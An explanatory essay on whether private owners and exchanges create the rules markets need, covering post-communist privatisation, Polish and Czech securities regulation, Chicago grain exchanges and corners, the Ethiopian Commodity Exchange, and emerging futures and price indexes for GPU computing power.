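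The new owners were mostly insiders. Managers and workers held about 70% of the shares in privatised firms, including about 17% held by managers. If managers who own 17% of a company transfer $1 million of its money to themselves, they lose $170,000 as shareholders but still gain $830,000 overall. Managers therefore had little reason to want a law that stopped them from taking the company's money, though they would want one that stopped officials from seizing the company.

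### Building a firm or stripping it

Hoff and Stiglitz (2004), in *After the Big Bang*, model when owners will support the rule of law. Each owner can either build the firm by investing in it or strip it by selling whatever assets can be sold and moving the money somewhere safe. Building pays better under the rule of law, because builders need partners who keep their contracts and must wait for their investment to pay off. Stripping works without law, and law may make it harder. Builders therefore support the rule of law, while strippers oppose it or don't care. The more owners strip, the less likely the rule of law becomes, which makes building less attractive to everyone else.

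Suppose building earns an owner $10 million if the rule of law arrives and $2 million if it doesn't, while stripping earns $3 million with law and $5 million without. If p is the chance that law arrives, building pays better when

2 + 8p > 5 − 2p, or p > 0.3.

Suppose also that the country has a 90% chance of getting the law if every owner supports it and a 10% chance if none does. If everybody builds, an owner expects $9.2 million from building and $3.2 million from stripping. If everybody strips, an owner expects $2.8 million from building and $4.8 million from stripping. Nobody has a reason to change course in either case, although every owner would be much richer if everybody built. A single owner can't move the country from stripping to building, because one more supporter barely changes the chance of getting the law. If that chance rises steadily with the share of builders, at least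 a quarter of the owners would have to build before the rest wanted to join them.

Owners also differ in how much they can get by stripping. In Hoff and Stiglitz's numerical example, this amount ranges evenly from 0 to 1, while building earns 1 with law and 0.25 without it. The chance of law is the square of the share of owners who support it. Suppose all owners start by building, and then the 10% who are best at stripping switch to it. The chance of law falls to 81%, building is now worth about 0.86, and 14% of owners would rather strip. Once they do, the chance falls to about 74% and a fifth of owners want to strip. This continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping and the chance of law is one in nine, even though no owner could earn more by stripping than by building under the rule of law.

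In the model, no owner is powerful enough to buy special protection from the state, which favours the rule of law. In Russia, some owners were powerful enough to do so. In 1995 Yeltsin, facing a difficult election, agreed to a scheme called "loans for shares" that let a few bankers and industrialists obtain some of the country's most valuable firms very cheaply in exchange for help with his campaign.

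Hoff and Stiglitz argue that people who have finished stripping assets may not need good courts at home to protect their fortunes, because they can send the money abroad and use another country's courts. Between 1995 and 2001, more than $15 billion to $20 billion a year left Russia, about 5% of its national income. In the example with two outcomes, if controls on moving money abroad cut the gains from stripping by $2.5 million, building would pay better even when law had only a 10% chance, and the bad outcome would disappear. But the controls would also need honest officials to enforce them.

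Hoff and Stiglitz expect asset stripping to be more common where a country has a lot of oil or metal, which an owner can sell abroad with little processing. Their figures for 14 post-communist countries fit this loosely. Where fuel and minerals made up less than 10% of exports, an average of 40% of firms did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property. Where the share was above 20%, the average was 68%. But in Moldova, which had the smallest share, 74% of firms lacked that trust. They also warn that bad law could itself increase the share of minerals in exports, because it hurts manufacturers more than mines.

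The model shows that private owners might not demand law, even if it would make nearly all of them richer. It can't show how many of Russia's owners stripped assets.

### Judges and regulators

Poland had its law in place before most of the new owners appeared. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares the Polish stock market with the Czech one, where the government left far more to private contracts. Shleifer, who helped make the prediction that institutions would follow ownership, also helped produce some of the best evidence for writing certain rules early.

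The paper is a reply to followers of Coase who think that investors and companies can protect themselves with well-written contracts. Enforcing such contracts requires a judge willing to work through complicated accounts. But judges are paid the same whether or not they do this, and in a poor or new legal system they may have little training in finance. A regulator whose career depends on catching offenders has more reason to investigate, but also more reason to punish innocent people.

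In the paper's model, an official must decide whether to punish a suspect. The official gains b from a just decision, which means punishing the guilty or releasing the innocent. Every punishment, just or not, brings an extra a, such as a better chance of promotion. An investigation reveals the truth but costs the official c in time and effort. If a share p of suspects are guilty, the official's three options are worth

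- release everyone: (1 − p)b
- punish everyone: a + pb
- investigate: b + pa − c

Take b = 10, c = 3 and p = 25%:

| Reward for each punishment (a) | Release everyone | Punish everyone | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent judge) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 (motivated regulator) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 8 (overmotivated regulator) | 7.5 | 10.5 | 9 |

The judge lets everyone go, the motivated regulator investigates, and the overmotivated one punishes everyone. If the law forces companies to publish more, so that an investigation costs only 2, investigating becomes worth 8 to the judge, and even the judge will do it. If an investigation costs 6, no reward will make an enforcer investigate, and a higher reward only shifts the enforcer from letting everyone go to punishing everyone. A government should therefore make the facts easy to find before it gives an enforcer strong incentives.

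### The Polish and Czech stock markets

Poland passed its securities law in March 1991 and gave enforcement to an independent commission with no other duties. The Czech law took effect in January 1993 and left supervision to an office in the finance ministry. Václav Klaus, the Czech finance minister and later prime minister, believed in freeing markets early even if they were weak at first.

Czech investors soon learned a new word, "tunnelling", which means that the people who control a company or fund take money out of it for themselves. Suppose an investment fund holds shares worth $10 million in a factory. The managers of the fund and the factory set up a company of their own abroad, and the fund sells it the shares for $4 million. The savers who own the fund lose $6 million. The factory then sells the new company $5 million of goods for $3 million, and the factory's remaining shareholders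 bear part of the $2 million loss.

Polish rules hindered almost every step, and the original Czech law contained none of them. In Poland, trades had to take place on an exchange, which had to ensure a uniform market, so a secret sale at less than half price was hard to arrange. A buyer who passed 10% of the votes had to disclose the stake, and one who passed 50% had to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The bank that held a fund's assets had to refuse instructions that broke the law. Polish companies had to publish monthly accounts and all important news, while Czech companies had to publish only yearly accounts and significant bad news.

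The Polish commission also concentrated on brokers, funds and banks instead of trying to watch every company and trader itself. These intermediaries were fewer and had licences to lose, and the commission made them check their customers. (Hadfield and Clark's plan to license private regulators for AI follows similar reasoning.) The commission could punish a broker directly, and a broker who objected had to go to court, so court delays hurt the broker rather than the commission. In 1994 the brokerage arm of Bank Śląski favoured insiders in allocating shares in the bank's own privatisation. The commission took away the brokerage's licence, against the wishes of the finance ministry.

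Glaeser and colleagues report large differences between the two markets by 1998:

| | Poland | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, end of 1995 | 65 | 1,698 |
| Listed companies, end of 1998 | 218 | 283 |
| Of these, on the main market | 198 | 10 |
| Private companies' first share sales for cash, 1991–98 | 136 | 0 |
| Money raised in public share issues, 1996–98 | $2.5 billion | $0 |
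| Value of all listed shares, 1998, as a share of GDP | 14% | 24% |

The Czech figures of zero leave out some sales of new shares to existing shareholders, for which there were no data, and $134 million that a foreign-controlled phone company raised in London. Glaeser and colleagues describe investors' losses from tunnelling as widespread but don't estimate a total. This omission matters because some of the money may have passed from some Czechs to others without much harm to the economy.

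### What two countries can show

Poland and the Czech Republic were a good pair to compare. Both began rapid reforms in 1990, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development rated them nearly the same on most of these. In a 1996 survey, confidence in the fair administration of justice scored 2.92 out of 6 in Poland and 2.93 in the Czech Republic. Their company laws were also similar.

Poland and the Czech Republic privatised very differently, though. The Czech government used vouchers and put more than 1,500 firms on the stock exchange almost at once, while Poland sold its large firms slowly by several methods. Many of the Czech firms were probably too small to be listed and would have left the exchange under any rules. The fall in Czech listings is therefore weak evidence about the effects of regulation.

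The absence of share sales by new private Czech firms is much better evidence, because voucher privatisation didn't create those firms. Poland had almost four times as many people, but at Poland's rate per person the Czech Republic would still have had about 37 such sales instead of none. Poland's economy also grew faster, which gave its firms more reason to raise money, and its better stock market may have been partly a result of that growth.

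Hungary is a rough test of the argument. Its rules were stricter than the Czech ones but weaker than Poland's in important respects. Its companies raised about $80 million by selling shares in 1997 and 1998, while Polish companies raised more than $2 billion. This fits the argument, but Hungary had also sold many of its best firms to foreigners, who didn't need a local stock exchange.

None of these comparisons can separate the effect of a motivated regulator from the effect of the rules it enforced, because Poland had both. The model suggests that they work best together. A government that copied the independent commission but let companies keep their accounts secret might get a zealous regulator with little information to act on.

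Demand from new owners does not seem to have produced the law in either Poland or the Czech Republic. Poland wrote its securities law when its new exchange had only a handful of listed companies, so shareholders can hardly have demanded it. The Czech government settled its rules before the investment funds existed, and Glaeser and colleagues attribute those rules to the government's economic philosophy rather than to lobbying.

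There were several private ways to protect the new Czech owners. The funds formed associations, but some of the most powerful members were themselves tunnelling. The Prague exchange could have written stricter rules, as a German exchange did for its Neuer Markt. Companies could have promised in their charters to treat investors well, but only the courts could have enforced the promise. A few Czech companies listed their shares in Vienna and Berlin, but they raised no money there, and Czech law still governed how they treated shareholders.

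The Czech government began tightening the rules in 1996 and created an independent commission in April 1998. So better law did follow trade, but about five years after the original act took effect and after the worst of the tunnelling. In a 1999 survey that Hoff and Stiglitz report, 55% of Czech firms did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property, compared with 25% of Polish firms. The tunnelling may have caused that gap, or the two countries' courts may have been less alike than the earlier ratings suggested.

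### A company law for weak courts

Russia tried to get around its weak courts with a different kind of company law. The law sets out how a company must make decisions, so that large outside shareholders can protect themselves with little help from a court. Two of its designers, the American law professors Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, explain the approach in *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (Kraakman and Black, 1998).

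One such rule is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to a single candidate for the board. On a board with nine seats, anyone with just over 10% of the votes can be sure of electing a director, who can then see what the managers are doing. Another rule requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a deal in which an insider has a personal interest. A judge only has to decide whether the votes took place, not whether the price was fair.

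Two years later, the same professors and a colleague, Anna Tarassova, wrote in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (Kraakman, Black and Tarassova 2000) that they had been among those who expected the profit motive to revive privatised firms soon, but it didn't. They concluded that rapid mass privatisation is likely to lead to massive self-dealing, in which insiders make deals with their own company at its expense, unless the country already has good controls on self-dealing. They thought a country just leaving central planning was unlikely to have such controls.

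According to Kraakman and colleagues, managers could excuse their self-dealing by saying, sometimes truthfully, that they had broken no law. Managers and the new rich also opposed a strong securities commission and tighter rules on self-dealing, and "what they didn't want, they didn't get." This is direct evidence against the prediction that owners would lobby for good law, and it comes from people who had supported fast privatisation.

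Self-enforcing law can still depend on courts. Cumulative voting helps an outsider only if somebody counts the votes honestly. If the manager refuses to count them, the outsider has to go to court, though the case is simpler than one about a fair price. The rule also needs outsiders with large stakes. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, by Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, surveyed 148 Russian voucher funds that held shares in about 5,000 firms, and found that the funds had little influence because insiders dominated.

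However, Russia passed its shareholder laws in 1995 and 1996, after it had turned most of its industry into companies controlled by insiders. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of how a self-enforcing law would work if it came before privatization. A country with weak courts might still do better with simple voting rules than with a law that requires judges to decide what is fair.

### The defence of fast reform

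Supporters of fast privatisation can argue that Russia had no better option. When privatisation began, managers already controlled the state firms in practice and could strip their assets. Waiting several years for good courts would have given them more time to do so. The argument is serious, but it doesn't explain why the programme gave the same managers so much of the ownership.

Russia also started from a worse position than its neighbours, after 74 years of communism and without strong independent organisations like Poland's Catholic Church and Solidarity trade union. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, blame two conditions at the time of privatisation. Planners had drawn the boundaries of firms in ways that made no sense in a market, and the programme had given the shares to insiders. The reformers inherited the boundaries but chose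 how to hand out the shares, although parliament left them little room.

Another defence of the prediction is that Russia never completed the reform. In 1992 government subsidies, mostly to firms, came to 21.6% of national income, and cheap credit from the central bank came to another 21%. A manager could earn more by pleasing politicians than by improving the factory. Boycko and colleagues warned in 1993 that the political allocation of money was the main obstacle to change. The defence is fair, but it doesn't make the prediction correct. If new owners would demand good law only after the government had stopped inflation, ended subsidies and cleaned up the banks, most of the institutions had to come first.

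Russia's economy also recovered after 1998. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that officials' handling of that scheme looked corrupt but rejects most other criticism of it. In Treisman's account, the firms involved later did far better than comparable state enterprises. Shleifer and Treisman argued in 2003 that Russia's corruption and weak protection of investors were typical of a middle-income democracy, and of the United States in parts of the 19th century. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that American courts of that period took contracts seriously, and quote a historian who calls the period a golden age of contract law.

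The recovery shows that private owners can run firms well without good law to protect outside shareholders. But the prediction was that owners would ask for such law, and the recovery doesn't show that.

### Evidence from more countries

Across 20 post-communist countries, economies tended to recover more where firms had more trust in the law. In the six countries where property was least secure, the economy was more than 30% smaller in 2000 than in 1989, according to the official figures that Hoff and Stiglitz use. But a collapsing economy can also ruin the courts, by reducing their funding and giving people more reason to cheat.

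Thorsten Beck and Luc Laeven tried to address this problem in *Institution Building and Growth in Transition Economies* (2006). They used a country's reliance on natural resources when the transition began and its number of years under socialism, neither of which the events of the 1990s could have changed. Countries with more of either built weaker institutions, and the institutional differences predicted by these two factors helped explain differences in growth. The method works only if both factors affect growth solely through institutions. That is doubtful, because a country with 70 years of planning also inherits more factories in the wrong places.

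*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003), which Shleifer also co-wrote, concludes that economists had put too much emphasis on the speed of reform, and that how well the new institutions worked mattered more. Russia carried out many reforms at least as fast as Central Europe but did worse, while China kept large state industries alongside its growing market and did best of all.

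Glaeser and colleagues warn that Poland's approach may not suit other countries. A state with enough power to stop private theft can also use that power to steal, so the best amount of regulation depends on the country and the trade. Diamond dealers can largely police themselves, but companies that sell shares to the public can't, because they deal with small investors who may never buy from them again. A powerful securities commission might have done less good in Russia than in Poland, since the people it was meant to control could have captured it. Glaeser and colleagues also note that neither Polish nor Czech judges were corrupt, so a regulator that followed the law had little reason to fear that a court would overturn its decisions.

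### Which laws owners want

Russian owners took more and more of their disputes to the commercial courts, but the same business class resisted rules on self-dealing. Both facts make sense if owners want law that makes other people pay their debts but not law that limits what they themselves can do. Good debt-collection law can therefore develop out of trade fairly easily. For rules that protect outsiders from the owners, someone else must demand them, or a government must write them before the owners are strong enough to object.

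The owners of large GPU clusters are likely to want courts that enforce a five-year lease. They have less reason to want a rule that stops them from using their own posted rates to move a price index, although buyers of futures contracts have reason to want one. AI developers have a similar reason to resist a rule that lets auditors see more. If the Czech funds are a guide, a trade association won't solve this problem when the rule would restrain its most powerful members.

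## Do commodity exchanges police their own traders?

A commodity exchange has more power over its members than most trade associations have over theirs, because a trader it expels loses access to the market. Exchanges have used that power to standardise goods, so that buyers and sellers know what a contract refers to, and to stop traders from cheating the market. The Chicago Board of Trade, which local merchants founded in 1848, was much better at standardising goods than at stopping cheating.

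### Grain grades and warehouse receipts

Around 1850, as grain shipments to Chicago grew, the operator of each of the city's elevators (tall warehouses that held grain until it went east) graded grain by its own standards, and did so erratically. Farmers therefore gained little by cleaning their grain, and Chicago wheat got a bad reputation. *The Efficient Scope of Private Transactions-Cost-Reducing Institutions* (Craig Pirrong, 1995) describes the Board of Trade at this time as a sleepy organisation that offered free meals to attract people to its meetings.

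In 1857 the Board set city-wide grades for wheat, corn, oats, rye and barley, appointed inspectors, and defined the bushel by weight instead of volume. This system was hard to run under the Board's original charter, so the Board asked the Illinois legislature for a new one, which let it hire inspectors and made their decisions binding on members.

Once any bushel of No. 2 wheat could substitute for any other, a grain elevator could store every owner's No. 2 wheat in the same bin and give each owner a receipt. Owners could sell their receipts without moving any grain, and merchants came to trust receipts much as they trusted banknotes, according to American Heritage.

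Standard grades also made futures possible. Merchants had long used "to arrive" contracts, which fixed a price for a later shipment but were hard to resell. Financial History (2018) credits elevators, railways and exchanges with starting the shift from these contracts to futures in the 1850s. Pirrong dates true futures trading to some time after 1862, at least five years after the Board set the grades. So the Board's members wrote the grades to make selling actual grain cheaper, and futures were a by-product.

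### What the elevator owners did

Elevator owners stored other people's grain but could also trade their own, which let them profit from the grades. Suppose No. 2 wheat must score at least 70 out of 100 for quality. A merchant stores 1,000 bushels that score 80, and the elevator owner mixes in 1,000 bushels of No. 3 that score 60. The mixture scores 70 and passes as No. 2. The merchant gets back worse wheat, and the elevator owner sells No. 3 wheat at the No. 2 price. If the two prices are ten cents a bushel apart, the owner makes $100.

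Other practices were plain fraud. Inspectors under pressure from elevator owners graded No. 2 wheat leaving the city as No. 1. Some elevators had equipment that drew grain back out of a railway car they had just loaded. At least once, elevator owners sold receipts for grain they didn't have, announced that the grain in store was spoiling, and bought the receipts back when the price fell.

These problems grew with the grain trade during the Civil War. The Board asked the elevator operators to reform inspection, register their receipts and report how much grain they held. Some agreed, but no agreement lasted. In 1870 the operators flatly refused to adopt measures against false receipts. Only five partnerships controlled the city's 17 elevators, so the merchants could hardly take their grain elsewhere.

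The Board then lobbied for state regulation. Illinois passed laws in 1865 and 1867, added an article on warehouses to its constitution in 1870, and passed a fuller act in April 1871 that covered inspection and capped storage prices. Ira Munn, an elevator owner, challenged the price cap as a taking of property without due process of law. The Supreme Court upheld the cap by seven votes to two on 1 March 1877, according to Oxford University Press. The ruling, Munn v. Illinois, allowed states to regulate private property "affected with a public interest". *Munn vs Illinois* (2014) notes that later decisions weakened this doctrine.

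| Rule in Chicago | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| City-wide grades and inspectors, 1857 | The Board, with a state charter | Worked until the wartime boom |
| Deposits against default, and suspension of defaulters | The Board | Lasted, and grew more detailed |
| Reliable inspection and reports of grain in store | The Board proposed it, and the state imposed it | Worked after some early difficulties |
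| Cap on storage prices, 1871 | The state | Probably had little effect |

By 1875, buyers in all the major markets accepted a Chicago inspection certificate as final. Traders had invented the standard, but the state had to force elevator operators to comply with it.

### Rules that help everyone and rules that don't

Pirrong argues that exchanges succeed when a rule benefits all the members whose cooperation it needs, and fail when it makes some of them much worse off. Any member could be the victim of a default, so members supported rules against it. They could also punish a defaulter with little loss to themselves, because the Board had more than 800 grain traders in 1870 and each could refuse to deal with one person and still trade with the rest.

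The grain elevators were harder to police because their operators profited from the abuses. Merchants who boycotted the elevators would have had nowhere to store grain and would have lost income. Any merchant who secretly broke the boycott would have done very well, and the operators would have helped hide it. The Board could have offered to pay the operators to stop, but each of its more than 1,000 members would have preferred to let the others pay. The operators could also have taken the money and carried on as before.

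Other exchanges had an easier task. In the 1870s the New York Produce Exchange and the railways created a grading system that let a railway deliver any carload of the right grade, instead of searching for the exact car a merchant had sent. Both sides saved money, and the system ran smoothly for decades.

Thieves took more than $750,000 worth of cotton in New Orleans in 1875. The city's cotton exchange posted guards on the waterfront and licensed the people who drew samples from bales. Theft by samplers fell by as much as 90%. The exchange needed the state's help, since its guards could make arrests only because the authorities had deputised them.

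Exchanges were also good at settling disputes about quality. At the Liverpool Cotton Association, two experts inspected the cotton and tried to agree on a price adjustment. If they couldn't, a third decided, and either side could appeal to a committee of nine. Bernstein (2001), in *Creating Cooperation*, reports that cotton traders still comply promptly with their industry's arbitration awards.

The best test of Pirrong's explanation comes from Chicago, where the Board fought the elevator operators again and won. By the early 1900s the operators were buying grain by telegraph after the exchange had closed, which kept their prices secret. In 1906 the Board ruled that members who bought after hours had to pay the price set at an auction at the end of the trading day. The operators lost money under this rule but obeyed it, because they now needed futures to protect themselves against price changes,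 and expulsion would have meant paying the higher commissions that the Board charged outsiders. The federal government sued the Board for restraining trade but lost in the Supreme Court.

An exchange can discipline powerful members if they need the exchange more than it needs them. The Board had gained this advantage partly by luck, because it began enforcing its commission rates in 1901 for unrelated reasons.

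### Why exchanges tolerated corners

The most damaging way to cheat a futures market was the corner, in which a trader buys more grain for delivery than the sellers can easily supply. For example, a trader might hold contracts to receive 1 million bushels in Chicago at $1 each when the sellers have only 600,000 bushels there. Bringing in the other 400,000 would cost the sellers $1.30 a bushel, so they will pay up to 30 cents a bushel to cancel those contracts. At 30 cents, the trader earns $120,000. The trader must still buy the 600,000 bushels and resell them. If the price has fallen to 90 cents by then, the trader loses $60,000 on the resale and makes $60,000 overall.

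Corners also moved goods to the wrong places. During two corners in American cotton, in 1903 and 1909–10, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States because the price there was so high, and the cotton went straight back when each corner ended. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) reports 124 corners and similar squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921.

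Several scholars have argued that exchanges have good reason to prevent this. The American judge and law professor Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1986 that an exchange that fails to take precautions can't survive for long, because customers will trade less or go elsewhere. Pirrong's *The Self-Regulation of Commodity Exchanges* (1995) disputes this argument on three grounds.

First, exchange members ignore much of the harm that corners cause. Some customers will keep trading even if corners cost them money, and many farmers and millers rely on the exchange's price without trading there. Suppose corners cost these customers, farmers and millers $5 million a year and cost the members $500,000. If a rule to stop corners would cost the members $1 million a year, they will reject it, even though it would save $5.5 million in total.

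The second is that competition between exchanges is weak. Traders prefer an exchange that already has many traders, because it is easier to find a buyer or seller there at a good price. A new exchange with better rules but few traders would be more expensive to use.

The third is that stopping a corner in progress moves a lot of money from one group of members to another. Pirrong explains in *Exchanges* that members feared an influential group would misuse a power to cancel or change contracts. They preferred an occasional corner to an exchange they couldn't trust to enforce a bargain. This is a respectable reason for doing nothing, so an exchange's failure to act isn't always a sign of greed.

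The historical evidence mostly supports Pirrong. Pirrong (1995) examined ten exchanges and found that they took few or no measures against manipulation before laws banned it. The Chicago Board of Trade repeatedly voted down rules against corners between 1867 and 1914, when corners were most common. If Easterbrook were right, the Board should have lost business to a stricter rival, but it became the most successful commodity exchange in the country.

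In a 1923 Supreme Court case, the government said that corners had recurred constantly before 1900 but were infrequent afterwards. No federal ban took effect until 1922, so something else must have made them rarer. Larger markets and cheaper transport might have made grain shortages less likely. The Board's own policing probably wasn't the cause, since the Board was still rejecting rules against corners.

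A stronger objection is that the state hasn't done much better. The Grain Futures Act of 1922 banned manipulation, and American law now also requires exchanges to police it. But according to Pirrong's 2017 survey, the CFTC, the futures regulator, had won only one manipulation case in court, and that case didn't involve a corner. In a 1987 decision, the CFTC cleared two traders of cornering Chicago wheat partly because there was plenty of wheat in Kansas City, even though bringing it to Chicago would have been expensive.

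Pirrong is generally critical of regulation, and blames Munn v. Illinois for opening the way to much wasteful regulation. But Pirrong would have a court or regulator penalize corners afterwards, based on the harm they cause. By then the court or regulator can check whether the price collapsed when the corner ended, as it should have if the trader had pushed it up. This remedy doesn't require officials to design the market beforehand, but it does require a law that defines the offence clearly and an enforcer who understands it.

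Pritchard (2003), in *Self-Regulation and Securities Markets*, is more hopeful about private policing and argues that stock exchanges can control abuses if the government gives them the tools. This supports supervising exchanges rather than leaving them alone.

Futures on computing power would settle in cash, so nobody could corner the market by demanding delivery, but a trader could still try to move the price index used to settle them.

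### Most new contracts fail

Even an honest exchange with a well-defined product may attract no trade. Carlton (1984), in *Futures markets*, found that most new American futures contracts between 1921 and 1983 failed, usually soon after launch. William Silber had earlier looked at 130 contracts launched between 1960 and 1977. Gorham and Kundu report in *A Half-Century of Product Innovation and Competition at U.S. Futures Exchanges* that only 24.6% of these reached 10,000 trades a year by their third year. The five largest exchanges succeeded twice as often as the five smallest.

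More recent figures are a little better. In *The Lifecycle of Exchange-traded Derivatives*, Cavanaugh and Penick (2014) found that about 80% of contracts had little or no trade in any given year since 1954. Between 1970 and 2000, a contract with no trade in one year had at least an 80% chance of having none the next year. In the 2000s, that chance fell to about 70%.

Carlton also listed the features that make a product suitable for futures trading. Its price should be uncertain, because otherwise nobody needs protection against price changes. The prices of slightly different versions should move together, so that one contract can protect the owners of all of them. Many firms should have a stake in the price, the total value of trade should be large, and the government should not interfere with the price.

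Fofana and Brorsen, in *Success and Failure of Agriculture Futures Contracts*, tested similar features on farm goods, using experts' ratings where there were no data. One feature, an active market in the good itself, perfectly predicted which goods had futures. This result calls for some caution, because the experts probably knew which goods had futures when they gave their ratings, and futures can themselves make the underlying market more active. But it fits the history of Chicago, where a large grain trade came before futures.

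These failures suggest that neither governments nor exchanges should expect to design a successful contract at the first attempt. Exchanges can be wrong often because a contract that nobody trades does little harm. In the 1980s two Chicago exchanges each spent about $1 million promoting share-index futures that failed badly, and both exchanges survived.

### An exchange built from a plan

The Ethiopian Commodity Exchange opened in Addis Ababa in April 2008. An economist, Eleni Gabre-Madhin, founded it and became its first head; it didn't grow out of a traders' club. She had studied Ethiopia's grain merchants after the government freed the grain trade in 1990, and found that many still dealt mainly with people they knew, judged grain by looking at it, and paid brokers to find them trading partners. She concluded that liberalisation alone had not produced a working grain market, and that somebody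 had to provide the missing institutions together.

The new exchange graded goods, stored them in approved warehouses, issued electronic receipts, handled payment and published prices. It offered trade for immediate delivery rather than futures. Its designers intended it mainly for grain, but few grain traders used it. Late in 2008 the government required most coffee to pass through the exchange, and later did the same with sesame. Those two crops then made up most of the exchange's business.

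In *The Ethiopian Commodity Exchange and Spatial Price Dispersion* (2017), Camilla Andersson, Mintewab Bezabih and Andrea Mannberg found that the gap in coffee prices between two towns narrowed when both had access to one of the exchange's warehouses. This suggests that the warehouses helped traders move coffee to where it was worth more.

The exchange's wider effect is hard to judge because coffee traders were required to use it. A comparison of coffee prices before and after 2008 would combine the effect of better grading and payment with the effect of closing the other ways to sell. Comparing towns with and without warehouses partly avoids this problem, because the trading rule applied in both, but the exchange may have chosen towns where trade was already improving. Neither comparison can show whether coffee traders would have used the exchange voluntarily. The best evidence on that comes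 from grain traders, who had a choice and mostly did not use the exchange.

The rule also hurt some coffee sellers. The exchange pooled coffee by region and grade, so foreign buyers could no longer trace a bag to a farm or washing station. Growers whose coffee was much better than its grade lost the chance to be paid more for it. Chicago's merchants had the same problem when their best wheat went into a common bin. Ethiopia's cooperatives and large coffee farms could still export directly, and the government later relaxed the rules for other exporters.

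## How rules are forming in the market for computing power

Chicago's merchants graded grain years before anyone traded futures on it, but exchanges want to launch futures on computing power while buyers and sellers are still working out what a standard hour on a chip is and what it normally costs. The rental market is already huge. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 provide computing worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is three times the bottom, which suggests that little is known about prices.

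### Terms, ratings and brokers

Providers and their customers have settled many of the basic terms themselves. Since 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has tracked rental prices for most major types of GPU, both on demand and for a common set of contract lengths from one month to five years. A renter can therefore ask several providers to quote for the same thing, such as 64 H100s for a year, and compare the quotes.

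Finding a provider with free machines can be harder. During the shortage of early 2026, SemiAnalysis compared renting a cluster of GPUs to buying drugs. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, also by SemiAnalysis, sorts the sellers into four groups: the largest cloud companies, the biggest specialised clouds (or "neoclouds"), newer and smaller neoclouds, and brokers, platforms and aggregators.

SemiAnalysis also introduces AI labs to neoclouds that have capacity, and it rates providers in its ClusterMAX system. Like the private judge at a medieval fair, the ratings let a renter check a provider it has never dealt with. They should work better for compute than for audits, because a renter who relies on an undeserved good rating will soon notice that the machines keep failing. But the same firm rates providers, helps them find customers and asks them for the prices in its index. A provider unhappy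 with its rating could stop answering the survey, and customers have to trust SemiAnalysis to keep the three jobs separate.

### Rival price indexes

Several exchanges have chosen different indexes for their futures. CME is working with Silicon Data. In May 2026, ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, announced futures on an index from Ornn, a company that builds financial markets for compute (ICE, 2026). Nodal Exchange, another American exchange, followed in September with a plan for futures based on Compute Desk's index, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* reports that Architect is also preparing a contract.

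The *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), by the London company CF Benchmarks, contains the most detailed set of index rules. It is a draft for internal discussion and the company's oversight body had not approved it, but it shows the choices any index maker faces.

| Index | What it measures | Where the prices come from |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | On-demand rents at neoclouds | Rents, adjusted for differences between GPUs |
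| Ornn | Spot rents | Completed deals only |
| Compute Desk | Rents for bulk reserved capacity | Private deals that the company verifies |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | On-demand rents for one H100 at neoclouds | Prices that providers post online |

Completed deals show what buyers paid, but outsiders can't see most of them. Posted prices are easy to check, though a provider can post a price that nobody pays. Silicon Data makes adjustments to compare unlike machines, and Bulusu (2026) describes the mathematics as complex in *Silicon Data’s Carmen Li details practicalities of GPU futures market*. More adjustments make it harder for traders to work out why an index moved.

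Under CF Benchmarks' draft, a program collects the posted prices of 15 providers every hour. It ignores any provider whose average price has changed by more than 33% since the last accepted reading or is more than 60% away from the middle of the group. It then averages the remaining listings, or repeats the previous value if fewer than five providers are left.

Each listing counts equally, so a provider with many listings has a large influence on the index. The draft therefore caps a provider's weight at 25%, but it applies the cap only once. Suppose one provider has 60 of 100 listings, a second has 16, and eight small ones have three each. The cap cuts the first provider from 60% to 25%, and the other 35 points go to the rest in proportion to their listings. This raises the second provider from 16% to 30%, above the cap. Traders tend to find such gaps when they can profit from them, but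 CF Benchmarks could close this one by repeating the step.

Like Silicon Data's index, the draft also leaves out the largest cloud companies. That stops the most powerful sellers from moving the index directly, but the index then covers fewer providers, so a medium-sized one can move it more. Prices for 13 of the 15 providers come through a single platform, Shadeform, so one fault there could affect nearly all of them.

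Some index makers have other interests in the market. DRW, a global trading firm, backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group (2026). Ornn runs a trading venue as well as an index. This doesn't show that anyone has misused an index, but Chicago's elevator operators also served other traders while trading for themselves, with bad results.

Companies usually address such conflicts with rules on how to run an index, and the private companies here have borrowed theirs from governments. Compute Desk says its indexes comply with the European Union's benchmark regulation and with the principles of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. In its draft, CF Benchmarks refers to the British version of the regulation and promises to consult users before any material change. Regulators wrote these rules for benchmarks in general, so companies could adopt them for compute indexes without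 waiting for a specific law.

### CME's contract

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gives the terms of its two contracts. One follows rents for Nvidia's H100 chip and the other for the newer B200. Each is cash-settled and covers 730 GPU-hours, so a one-cent change in the hourly price changes a contract's value by $7.30. At $2.50 an hour, a contract covers $1,825 of rent.

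CME would list a contract for each of the next 36 months. A company could protect itself against price changes for three years, but CoreWeave's customer contracts last about five years on average, so the last two years would be unprotected. Trading would be cheap, since a customer who isn't a member of the exchange would pay $5.50 to buy a contract and $1.35 to settle it. Together, these fees would add less than one cent to the hourly price.

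Two traders could also privately agree on a price for five or more contracts, as long as they reported the trade within 15 minutes. This rule is strict compared with the rental market, where companies keep most of their prices secret.

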